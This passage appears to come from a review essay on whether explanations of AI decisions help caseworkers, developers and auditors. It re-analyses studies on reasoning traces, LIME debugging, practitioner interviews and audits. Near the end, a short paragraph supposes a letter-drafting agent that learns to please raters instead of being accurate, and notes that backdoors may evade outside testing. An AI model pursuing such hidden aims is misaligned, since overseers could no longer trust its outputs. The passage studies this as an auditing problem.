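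Omissions also seem to be common. Park and colleagues collected ordinary reasoning from six current models and found omissions in roughly 56–68% of it. GPT-5.2, one of the six, judged the reasoning, and two people checked a sample of its judgements. Some of these omissions are probably harmless, because people leave out steps too obvious to mention, and a reader who doesn't report such a gap hasn't necessarily been careless. Using a second model to check the reasoning is not an easy remedy either. With a general prompt, automatic checking caught 31% of the omissions. With a prompt specifically about omissions, it caught 90% but also reported problems in half of the intact reasoning.

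Trust ratings correlated strongly with agreement (0.82) and more weakly with reporting an error (−0.45). People lowered their trust once they thought they had found a problem, so Park and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that trust is decoupled from scrutiny. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact reasoning. Because the ratings depended on whether people had noticed something wrong and whether they liked the verdict, a researcher could not tell from the ratings alone whether the reasoning was sound.

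The wording of the reasoning also affected how often people reported errors. Park and colleagues rewrote some of it with words such as "definitely" and "clear", and some with words such as "might" and "perhaps". People reported errors in 40.5% of cases with the confident wording and 50.4% with the hedged wording, while trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include the intact reasoning, where reporting an error is a mistake, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms with the confident wording. However, Park and colleagues say the effect was strongest for missing steps.

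Moral verdicts are an unusual test because people can reasonably disagree with the supposedly correct one. The council's rules are more definite, and a caseworker knows them better than a passer-by knows the ethics of a photograph. But she may have read dozens of files that day, and nobody has just asked her to check the reasoning for errors.

### A worked example: answers that people cannot check

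Palod and colleagues tried to minimise the effect of people's own knowledge on the comparison. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but would seldom be able to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants received $3 for taking part and up to $0.25 for each correct judgement.

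Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with the model's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by another model in fewer than 250 words;
- the answer with an argument that it was correct;
- the answer with arguments both for and against it.

A third model wrote the arguments. For the one-sided argument, the instruction was to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

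| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Because half the answers were wrong, the formula for accuracy becomes $(a + 1 - b)/2$, and the share of wrong answers that people rejected is

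$$1 - b = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - a$$

With the reasoning trace, people rejected 2 × 60.5 − 75.0 = 46.0% of wrong answers. They rejected 45.8% when they saw no explanation and 53.1% when they saw arguments for and against. The paper also reports accuracy and recall (the share of correct answers accepted) from slightly different counts, which give about 47% with no explanation, 45% with a trace and 53% with both arguments by the same calculation. In both sets of figures, the trace made almost no difference to how often people rejected wrong answers.

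In this sample, traces raised acceptance of correct answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This doesn't fit the paper's main claim, which is that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. The claim is roughly right for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of correct answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. People who saw traces were as accurate as those who saw arguments for and against, but they recognised more of the correct answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones.

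This paper measures "false trust" by behaviour rather than ratings, as the share of the answers people accepted that were wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so false trust equals $b/(a+b)$. For no explanation, this is 54.2/(60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%, the highest of the five conditions. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. Their results show the opposite. They also write that only arguments for and against brought false trust below the level for no explanation, when all four types of explanation did.

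False trust can also fall while overreliance rises, as it did with the one-sided argument. People who saw the argument accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for people who saw no explanation, but they accepted so many more correct answers that a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong. A council that wanted to approve fewer wrong refusals would look at overreliance, the share of wrong answers accepted. False trust is more relevant to someone who sees only the accepted recommendations and wants to know how many are wrong.

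The statistical tests are inconclusive. Palod and colleagues tested every other condition against arguments for and against, but never tested traces against no explanation, which is the comparison their claim needs. Participants given arguments for and against were more accurate than those given no explanation (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than those given the one-sided argument (p = 0.017). Arguments for and against did not differ significantly from traces on any measure of judgement, or from no explanation in the share of wrong answers accepted (p = 0.156). Neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for the twelve comparisons made. A simpler comparison in the same appendix puts the accuracy advantage of arguments for and against over no explanation between −2.6 and +17.0 percentage points, a range that includes zero.

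The missing comparison can be estimated roughly from the counts, since people judged about 100 wrong answers in each condition. A trace could plausibly lower or raise the acceptance of wrong answers by up to 14 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because each participant judged several answers. So the experiment doesn't establish whether traces mislead people.

The effect of explanations seems to have depended on how much people already knew. Those who said they knew a problem's answer immediately did best with no explanation (80.0% accuracy) and worse with a trace (63.6%). Those who said they could not solve the problem were right 46.7% of the time with no explanation, slightly worse than guessing, and 58.9% of the time with a trace. In that group, traces also led to the least false trust, with arguments for and against next. However, each condition had only about 200 judgements split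 across three groups, so a handful of answers could change the order.

After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said it had for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces, although a different model had written the arguments without information about how the answer was reached. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). A designer who used these ratings to select an explanation for the council would have chosen the one-sided argument, which had the most overreliance of any condition.

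The ranking also depends on how often the model is wrong. Palod and colleagues deliberately made it wrong half the time, since overreliance is hard to observe when a model rarely errs. If the model were right nine times in ten and people still accepted and rejected answers at the same rates, the one-sided argument would lead to correct judgements in about 71% of cases, and arguments for and against in about 66%. Accepting every answer would give 90%. These figures are not predictions, since people would surely become more accepting as they learned how good the model was. But they do show that the council would need to know its own model's error rate before using results like these to choose an explanation.

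### A worked example: finding the mistake in a trace

Some explanations may make mistakes easier to find than others, even when they describe the same solution. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for a model's reasoning with 50 participants recruited from university courses. They kept only the 27 problems in school arithmetic, logic and factual question answering that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then planted a single mistake in some of the reasoning traces.

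The six formats come from different ways of prompting a model. The model can answer directly, reason step by step, or make a plan and then carry it out. It can also break the problem into smaller questions and answer them in order, adapt a stored template for that type of problem, or solve the problem several times and take the most common answer. Participants looked for the mistake, if they thought there was one, and at the end of the session chose the format that had helped them most.

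| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Mistake located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 13 of 50 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Step by step | 11 of 50 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Smaller questions | 11 of 50 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| Template | 7 of 50 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| Direct answer | 3 of 50 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Several solutions | 0 of 50 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |

The remaining five people saw no difference. "Mistake located" counts only cases where a participant pointed to a particular step. A "false alarm" is any response to a correct trace other than "no error", so it includes responses from people who said they could not tell.

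Most people preferred a plan followed by a solution, but that format was among the worst for locating the mistake. Plain step-by-step reasoning was the best. Even with these small numbers, chance is unlikely to explain that difference. The difference in false alarms is much less certain. Lim and colleagues emphasise that people raised false alarms 2.7 times as often with smaller questions as with step-by-step reasoning, but that is five cases compared with two, and they report no significance tests.

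The gap between preference and performance is also narrower than the paper suggests. Only two preference votes separate the plan from step-by-step reasoning. The paper reports that participants picked the smaller-questions format as the best for catching mistakes, but their answers varied with the question. Sixteen people said step-by-step reasoning made it easiest to detect incorrect steps, and 9 chose smaller questions. For identifying what had gone wrong, 13 chose smaller questions and 10 chose step-by-step reasoning. People located the most mistakes in those two formats. Their answers about confidence matched their performance less well. The plan got 16 votes for making them feel most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning got 4.

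In every format, participants easily noticed that something was wrong, at rates between 92% and 96%. This may be partly because each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with a mistake and some without, so a correct version could reveal the mistake in another. A caseworker sees only one version. The test also differed between formats, because in the factual questions Lim and colleagues planted mistakes only in the smaller-questions and template formats. Every planted mistake was a wrong calculation or a false premise, so nobody had to notice a missing step, which was the hardest kind of flaw for Park and colleagues' participants.

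These results concern errors in the reasoning, and the final answers were all correct before the errors were added. A caseworker who finds a flawed step still has to decide whether the recommendation is right, since a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

### Can the user check the answer?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2024) argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the system's answer. They propose this as a general reason why explanations so often fail to produce complementary performance. Anyone can check a solved maze by following the line from the entrance to the exit, without knowing how the program found the route. By contrast, the coloured words on the caseworker's screen show her that "staying with my sister" counted towards refusal, but she can't use them to check whether refusal is correct.

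On this view, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. Suppose the screen reads, "No rent liability: the file contains no written agreement." The caseworker can open the file, find the agreement, and see that the recommendation is wrong. The false statement helps her catch the error whether or not the agreement's supposed absence influenced the model.

The theory predicts the benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' study, since a source gives people something to check the answer against. It also predicts the contrast between contradictions and missing steps, because readers can check two contradictory statements against each other but have no statement to check when a step is missing.

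Palod and colleagues' results fit Fok and Weld's claim less well. Participants could not verify the answers to the chosen problems, yet explanations still seemed to help. Accuracy was about 53% with no explanation and 60% with a trace. If that gain is real, participants must have got something from the traces other than a full check of the answer. They may have checked individual steps or noticed signs of trouble. When they found a trace unhelpful, they mostly rejected the answer, and they were right to do so more often than not. DeepSeek-R1's traces include remarks such as "But wait" when the model returns to an earlier step, and a trace full of them might look less trustworthy. Nobody tested whether such remarks had this effect, and the gain itself is uncertain. But if the gain is real, the strict version of Fok and Weld's claim, that explanations help *only* through verification, can hold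 only if "verify" is defined broadly.

The theory also leaves out people who can already check the answer themselves. A caseworker who knows the rules on relatives by heart and has the agreement in front of her doesn't need an explanation of the model's recommendation. Similarly, Palod and colleagues' most confident participants did best without an explanation.

### Is checking worth the effort?

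Users may not read an explanation even when it would help them check an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, people will tend to accept the answer or do the task themselves. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier. This would account for the mixed record of explanations without assuming that people are lazy or gullible.

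Long reasoning traces appear to take a lot of time and effort to check. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, gave nine experienced users of reasoning models a trace that contained errors and asked them to find the errors and their causes. Several complained about its length and lack of a summary. Four said they could not trace the conclusions back to their premises because the model corrected itself and changed direction. Some searched the web to check individual steps, which takes still more time. A caseworker is unlikely to read forty traces a day if experienced users struggle with one.

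One response is to shorten the trace, but a short text can be harder to check. In an example that Palod and colleagues reproduce, the full trace works through an integral line by line, and the summary replaces most of this with a remark that the necessary calculations give the result. The summary takes a few seconds to read, but a reader who wanted to check the calculation would have to do it herself. Accuracy was 57.5% with summaries and 60.5% with full traces. In a sample of this size, a three-point difference is no evidence that summaries are worse, but it also gives no sign that they are better.

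Lim and colleagues' results give the theory partial support. Participants found step-by-step reasoning the easiest format to understand and located the most mistakes in it, while they found the template format the hardest and located the fewest. The smaller-questions format does not fit this pattern, because participants rated it the second hardest to understand but located 19 of 21 mistakes. Breaking a solution into separate questions may make it tedious to read as a whole but easy to check piece by piece. Ratings of how easy a format is to understand are also only a rough measure of the effort of checking it. Lim and colleagues recorded how long participants took on each item, which would be a better measure, but did not report the times.

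Software could take over part of the checking. Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a trace into steps, looks up factual claims on the web, tests the logic of other steps with a theorem prover, and diagrams which steps depend on which. The 16 people they interviewed found it useful for locating errors and their causes, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether people made better decisions with it. In the case of the one-sided arguments, people's opinions of usefulness were misleading. The tool also flags a factual claim as an error when it finds no sources or conflicting ones, so users have the extra work of sorting out false alarms.

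Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on what the user stands to gain. Palod and colleagues' participants could earn a quarter of a dollar for a correct judgement. A caseworker may have a target for files closed per day and hear about a wrong refusal only if the applicant appeals. Then even a quick check might not seem worth making, and the council could change that more easily by altering the target than by redesigning the explanation.

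### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Miller, whose account of contrastive explanation came up earlier, has since questioned the practice of explaining recommendations. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that a system should help people weigh the options themselves by giving evidence for and against each one, instead of recommending an answer and justifying it. Someone who sees a recommendation first has little reason to consider the alternatives, and an explanation of it keeps their attention on that option.

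For the sister's case, the caseworker would see no "refuse" on her screen. She might see this instead:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Award | Pays £90 a week; signed agreement in April | Agreement dates from after she moved in |
| Refuse | Rent for March may lack an agreement | Rules accept rent owed to a relative under a written agreement |

This would make the agreement hard to overlook and highlight the one real question in the file, which is what to do about March.

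Among these experiments, Palod and colleagues' comes closest to testing Miller's proposal. People who saw arguments for and against the model's answer accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the argument in favour (46.9% against 58.0%). They still accepted more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, so the opposing arguments had not simply made them suspicious of everything. This is encouraging for Miller's proposal, subject to the doubts about the statistics, but it doesn't test the proposal directly. Participants always saw the model's answer, and the arguments were about that answer alone, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people aren't given a recommendation.

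Another difficulty is that the opposing arguments can be weak. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, the model's answer is correct, and the case against it lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a result, none of which the answer contains. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell such a list from a real objection. If every file came with objections like these, caseworkers would probably learn to skip them.

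A model that classifies the sister's payments as a contribution to household costs may also fail to list the agreement as evidence for an award. The table would then look balanced but lack its most important entry, and Park and colleagues found that readers are worst at noticing omissions. The council could reduce this risk by building the table from its own rules, with a fixed line for each condition for an award and a link to the document that meets it. If the line for "written agreement" were empty, the caseworker would know to look for one.

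## What explanations do for developers

Unlike the caseworker, the council's developer can test an explanation by changing the model and seeing what happens. If the refusal depends on the words "staying with my sister", a repair aimed at that phrase should turn it into an award. The developer also has weeks and thousands of files, while the caseworker has ten minutes and one file, so explanations ought to help the developer if they help anyone.

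### Debugging with explanations

A bug in a language model usually comes from its training data and not from a mistyped line of code. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 studies in which people used explanations to find and repair such faults, mostly in text classifiers. The procedure has four steps, which developers can repeat:

1. Show people explanations of some of the model's predictions, such as highlighted words.
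2. Collect their corrections. They might mark a word that the model should not rely on, or point out a wrong label in the training data.
3. Change the data or the model accordingly.
4. Test the new model and look at fresh explanations.

People who correct a model need to know the task. Any caseworker knows that rent owed to a relative can count, but the council's developer may not. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think it is safer to ask developers or experts on the team for corrections than to ask end users. Explanations of a faulty model tend to lower people's trust in it, and studies disagree about whether letting people correct the model restores that trust.

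The quickest repair is to edit the model's weights directly. In one reviewed study, Smith-Renner and colleagues raised a word's weight by 20% for the class that people said it supported and cut it by 20% for the other class. This needs no retraining, but it works only for simple models that store a weight for each word, and it isn't clear that 20% is the best amount. With any model, developers can correct the training data by removing misleading words, fixing labels or adding examples, and then retrain. They can also change the training itself, for instance by switching off learned features that people judged irrelevant and retraining the model with the rest.

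For the council, correcting the data is the obvious choice. Suppose the temporary staff did label payments to relatives as household contributions. The developer could look for the responsible files with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a particular training example had been missing. Koh and Liang tested this kind of repair in 2017 by flipping a random 10% of the labels, then restoring the true labels of suspicious examples found with the method. The council's errors would be harder to spot than random ones because the staff followed an instruction, so the wrong labels agree with each other. The developer would need someone who knows the rule to recognise them.

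### A spurious word in a newsgroup classifier

In a standard example, a classifier decides whether a post comes from an online discussion group on atheism or one on Christianity. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a version that reached 92.4% accuracy on test posts, which looks excellent. For one post, the model gave atheism a probability of 0.58, and LIME gave the word "Posting" a score of 0.15 towards atheism. Without that word, the probability should fall to about 0.43, and the model would choose Christianity.

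"Posting" is part of the email header and has nothing to do with religion. It appears in 21.6% of the training examples but only twice in the Christian class, so the model learned to treat it as a sign of atheism. The test posts have the same quirk, which means that the test rewards the mistake. (The figure of 0.43 is only LIME's estimate, which a developer can check in seconds by deleting the word and running the classifier again.)

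In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used feedback from crowdworkers to revise a similar classifier. They showed the workers LIME's explanations for ten posts, and the workers marked words that should not have mattered. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the model, then repeated the process twice. One round may not be enough, because a model retrained without "Posting" can rely on another header word or an author's name instead, which developers can see only in the next set of explanations.

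To test whether the repairs had worked, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject from outside the newsgroups. These pages did not have the headers and regular authors that the model could have used to identify the subject. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that the model generalised better after every round of repairs.

This success was partly due to the web pages. Poor accuracy on them would have warned a developer that something was wrong, even without LIME, but the explanations showed which words were responsible. A developer who knew how newsgroup posts look could also have deleted all the headers before training, without any explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report a criticism of the whole line of research, that the bugs are often so obvious that simple text cleaning would remove them. Five of the 15 studies they reviewed used this same collection of posts.

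### Bugs the method misses

Developers can miss rare bugs because they look at only a few explanations. "Posting" appears in about one post in five, so a random sample of ten would miss it about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). The same sample would miss a misleading phrase that appeared in one file in a hundred 90% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues made such bugs easier to find by choosing explanations that overlapped as little as possible. Developers could also explain only the predictions that the model got wrong, but they would have to know which those are, and the council's own labels may be wrong in the same way as its model.

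An explanation that summarises the whole model avoids the sampling problem, but it may be too coarse to reveal a subtle fault. Lertvittayakumjorn had earlier helped to build FIND, a debugging tool that relies on such summaries. It worked better on gender bias in an abusive-language detector than on the less obvious problems that arise when a model trained on reviews of one type of product is used on reviews of another.

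A misleading word can also look reasonable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about cryptography from posts about electronics. For one post, LIME picked out "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". The paper describes these words as relevant and says the model seems very credible. But Netcom was an internet provider and "sternlight" looks like a surname, so two of the three words may be artefacts of the kind LIME is supposed to expose. For another post, the words were clearly uninformative, so a developer's opinion of the model would depend on which post she read first.

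The council's bug would also be difficult to fix because it lies in the combination of "staying" and "sister". If caseworkers marked both words and the developer deleted them from the training data, the model would lose information it needs for other claims. In a study of hate-speech detection, Yao and colleagues (2021) let people describe combinations, such as a particular word directly before a hateful one, and say how the scores should change. This method suits the sister's case better, but it requires more from the people giving feedback.

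The model also ignores the signed agreement, which it should use. On a coloured screen, the ignored phrase just looks pale. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that confirming or removing what a model has learned is easier than adding new knowledge, which may not appear in the explanation at all. The developer could write new training examples in which a written agreement changes the outcome, but only after a caseworker noticed the omission.

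It is uncertain how far this research applies to current systems. Only two of the 15 studies used pre-trained language models, and those were small by today's standards. Four studies simulated the human feedback, and all 15 used English text. None measured the full cost of producing explanations, collecting corrections and retraining, which matters more as models grow. One study found that feedback improved a model only slightly when it was already reasonably good.

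### Where early deployments sent their explanations

Around 2019, organisations that used explanations mostly gave them to machine-learning engineers who were checking or debugging a model, rather than to the people affected by its decisions. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. This finding comes from the 30 or so interviewees who described what their organisations had already tried. The other 20 or so were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and debugging was one of the main things they wanted them for.

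A table in the paper describes eight of these uses. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. One of the five resembles the council's case. An organisation hoped to tell applicants for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, about errors in their applications and how to correct them. The table nevertheless lists machine-learning engineers as the audience.

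Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could leak private training data. Others reflected accidental patterns that would have confused a customer but were useful to an engineer. For example, one company found that its raised-cheek detector relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An insurer tried influence functions to show drivers which past customers had most affected their premiums. The method was slow and kept returning a few very unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium. The council's developer might have the same trouble when looking for mislabelled files.

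Many of the organisations judged explanations by how well they matched an expert's intuition. One that worked with lenders found that LIME, unlike Shapley values, gave explanations that people did not expect. LIME's scores vary between runs, which is a fair reason to distrust them. But a match with intuition shows only that an explanation is plausible, and a developer who discards surprising explanations may discard one that reveals a bug.

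These interviews are dated because they took place before millions of people could ask a chatbot to explain its own answer. Most of the organisations that had tried explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in explaining their models than the average company.

### Data scientists who misread the tools

Developers with technical training can still misread an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each used either SHAP or a tool that displayed a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and can therefore be drawn in full.

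The researchers prepared six issues that data scientists often encounter. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, to imitate careless filling-in of missing values. This produced a sharp peak at 38 in the plots. Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense.

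On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. This average overstates how well they found defects in the data, because the two issues that most people caught did not require finding one. One was whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, and the other was whether 20 misclassified cases were enough to suggest improvements. The other four issues were defects in the data, and the 11 participants made only 11 correct identifications of these, an average of one each. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

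Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a plot for a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand it at all. Yet about two thirds thought the model was ready, or nearly ready, to deploy. Participants who saw manipulated plots, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important, had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. People with more experience, and those who read the plots more accurately, were more cautious about deployment.

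Some of this may be less alarming than it sounds, because a developer can use a plot to find the peak at 38 without being able to define the units on the axis. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble separating these levels of understanding. Nobody in the study worked without a tool, so it cannot show whether the tools made people better or worse at finding problems. The data were also tables of numbers and categories, not text. In a later study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of ten practitioners used a different tool successfully despite struggling with the background concepts. That paper recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced people. Kaur and colleagues' participants had received printed tutorials too, so a handout alone is evidently not enough.

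### Practitioners' views in 2023 and 2024

Neither of those studies was specific to language. Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had worked on explanations for NLP systems, and reported the results in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Eleven said that the methods they used were insufficient for their goals. SHAP was the most widely used (8 of 15), followed by LIME (7), although researchers had criticised both for years.

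Seven participants thought that "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs and decisions, and ten connected interpretability with its internal workings, so some people evidently saw a difference in emphasis even though they would use either word. Because of this confusion, a client who asks for an explainable system may expect reasons that a customer can follow but receive a chart of SHAP scores from the developer.

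Participants in Dhaini and colleagues' study mainly wanted explanations to justify a model's outputs and win the trust of clients or users. Several also named debugging, but it came up less often. Bhatt and colleagues found something different, but they recorded who received explanations, not why people wanted them. A developer may adopt SHAP to reassure a client and end up as the only person who looks at the scores.

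Developers were dissatisfied partly because they had no agreed way to judge whether an explanation was good or to compare the output of different methods. Some software packages were also poorly maintained. The usual methods were slow, and participants considered them infeasible for very large models. In one example, an engineer lacked the medical knowledge to interpret explanations of decisions about medical texts. An engineer at the council who had never read the housing rules would have the same problem.

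Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are. The researchers contacted 94 people, of whom 14 agreed to take part, and one more joined through a referral. Those who agreed may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. At least five participants were academics, and the paper gives the number from industry as ten in one place and nine in another. Most of the participants' projects involved classification, for which SHAP and LIME are well suited, so the interviews provide little evidence about developers who work with agents or long reasoning traces.

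### Judging interpretability by what it lets people do

Some researchers who develop the methods share this dissatisfaction. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field mainly lacks a standard for success. They propose actionability, the extent to which a finding about a model leads to concrete decisions or changes outside interpretability research. An action counts only if people take it in response to the finding and would not have taken it otherwise.

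They assess actionability along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely somebody has specified the action, and validation is how much evidence there is that it works. The council's developer, who has found components that respond to mentions of living with family, could report the finding at several levels:

| What the developer reports | Concreteness | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| "This may help to make the model fairer." | Low | Low |
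| "Switch off these components whenever the file contains a written agreement." | High | Low |
| The same instruction, with results from 500 old files showing fewer wrong refusals and no new errors elsewhere | High | High |

The test on old files has to include claims that the council should refuse, since switching off the components might make the model approve more claims whether or not they are valid. Orgad and colleagues call this requirement specificity, meaning that the intervention should change the target behaviour without affecting other behaviour.

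They also want researchers to compare their methods with simpler ones. Much research compares interpretability methods only with each other, which they call grading on a curve. The developer might instead add a sentence to the model's instructions, such as "Rent owed to a relative counts if there is a written agreement." That takes a minute and requires no access to the network. The developer could also fine-tune the model, training it further on selected examples. If either works as well as switching off components, the council has no practical reason to prefer the more complicated repair.

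Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of methods for steering language models, or pushing their outputs in a chosen direction. Prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed methods based on a model's internal representations. This is serious evidence against using those methods for steering, but they have other uses, including diagnosis. The developer can write the sentence about relatives only after learning that relatives are the problem, and research on the model's components is one way to learn that. A fair test of an interpretability method for diagnosis would be to give two groups of developers the same faulty model, let only one group use the method, and count the bugs each group finds and repairs.

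Their other figure is less persuasive. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who explicitly said the work was not actionable enough. That share is notable given the workshop's theme, but it is very weak evidence about interpretability research as a whole, because a single reviewer's objection was enough to count and reviewers there were presumably stricter about actionability than reviewers elsewhere.

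Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives for the problem. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring an application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Many experiments also use small models that predict a single token, while real systems write long passages. Most methods need access to a model's weights, so a council that rents its model through a commercial service could not switch off any of the model's components.

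The main objection to their proposal is that nobody can tell in advance which findings will be useful. David Bau made this case for curiosity-driven research in a 2025 essay, *In Defense of Curiosity*. Some of Orgad and colleagues' own examples support him, because they involve findings that would have scored poorly on validation when they were new. They credit the discovery of induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern, with influencing the design of Mamba, a later type of language model. They also describe how an early account of certain layers as a store of keys and values led to methods for editing what a model knows.

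Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree with Bau. They want researchers to track actionability as one measure of progress, not to abandon work that has no immediate use. This concedes a good deal, because it gives reviewers no way to distinguish a promising exploratory paper from one that will lead nowhere. Their better argument is that using a finding also tests it. If the developer switches off the "family" components and the model still refuses applicants who live with relatives, her account of the refusals was wrong or incomplete, and she might not have discovered this just by studying the network.

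## What explanations do for auditors and regulators

An auditor of the council's model often sees only what the council and its supplier let her see, which may be a folder of documents, a login, or just the explanations that the council sends out. Herrera cites a framework in which regulators require formal justification and auditability, while users want intelligibility and fairness. An explanation that satisfies the applicant may therefore be of very little use to an auditor.

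### A reason, a pattern or an aim

An auditor may want a reason for one decision, evidence about how the system behaves in general, or evidence about the goals it learned in training.

To answer the refused applicant's complaint, the auditor needs a reason for the refusal. The auditor can change the phrase about the sister and run the model again, which both produces a counterfactual explanation and checks it. Highlighted words or a reasoning trace might suggest which phrase to change, but the auditor would still need the second run to know whether the phrase mattered.

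A question about general behaviour often needs no explanation at all. Suppose the auditor takes 400 old files in which the applicant pays rent to a relative under a written agreement. She makes a copy of each file in which the landlord is a stranger and nothing else is different. In 92 pairs, the model refuses only the version with the relative. In 12 pairs, it refuses only the version with the stranger. (The numbers are invented.) The gap in refusal rates and its standard error are

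$$\frac{92-12}{400}=0.20 \qquad\qquad \frac{\sqrt{92+12-(92-12)^2/400}}{400}\approx 0.023$$

so a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 15 to 25 percentage points. The council's rules treat the two arrangements alike, which means that the auditor has found a fault without looking inside the network or asking anyone for a reason. Policymakers, as Orgad and colleagues point out, rely on system-level summaries of fairness or compliance, and a comparison of refusal rates is one.

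Such a test is enough when the question concerns outputs, the auditor chooses the files herself, the files resemble those the council receives, and the model she tests is the one in use. However, it can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in none of $n$ randomly chosen files, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). After 1,000 files with no fault, a fault could therefore still affect about 0.3% of applicants, or 120 people a year in a council that receives 40,000 applications annually.

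A model's aims matter more for general models and agents than for classifiers. Suppose the council adds an agent that drafts decision letters, and its developers train it on caseworkers' ratings. It might learn to write accurate letters, or to write whatever caseworkers rate highly. On most files, both aims would lead to the same letter, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish what a model optimises for without interpretability. They also doubt that testing from outside can rule out backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. They are right about outside testing, but no existing interpretability method can fully establish a model's aims either.

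### What the GDPR gives a person

The council in the example pays in pounds, but suppose for the legal questions that it is in an EU member state. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

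Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires an explanation of automated decisions by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the GDPR's non-binding introduction. The leading judgment on the question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

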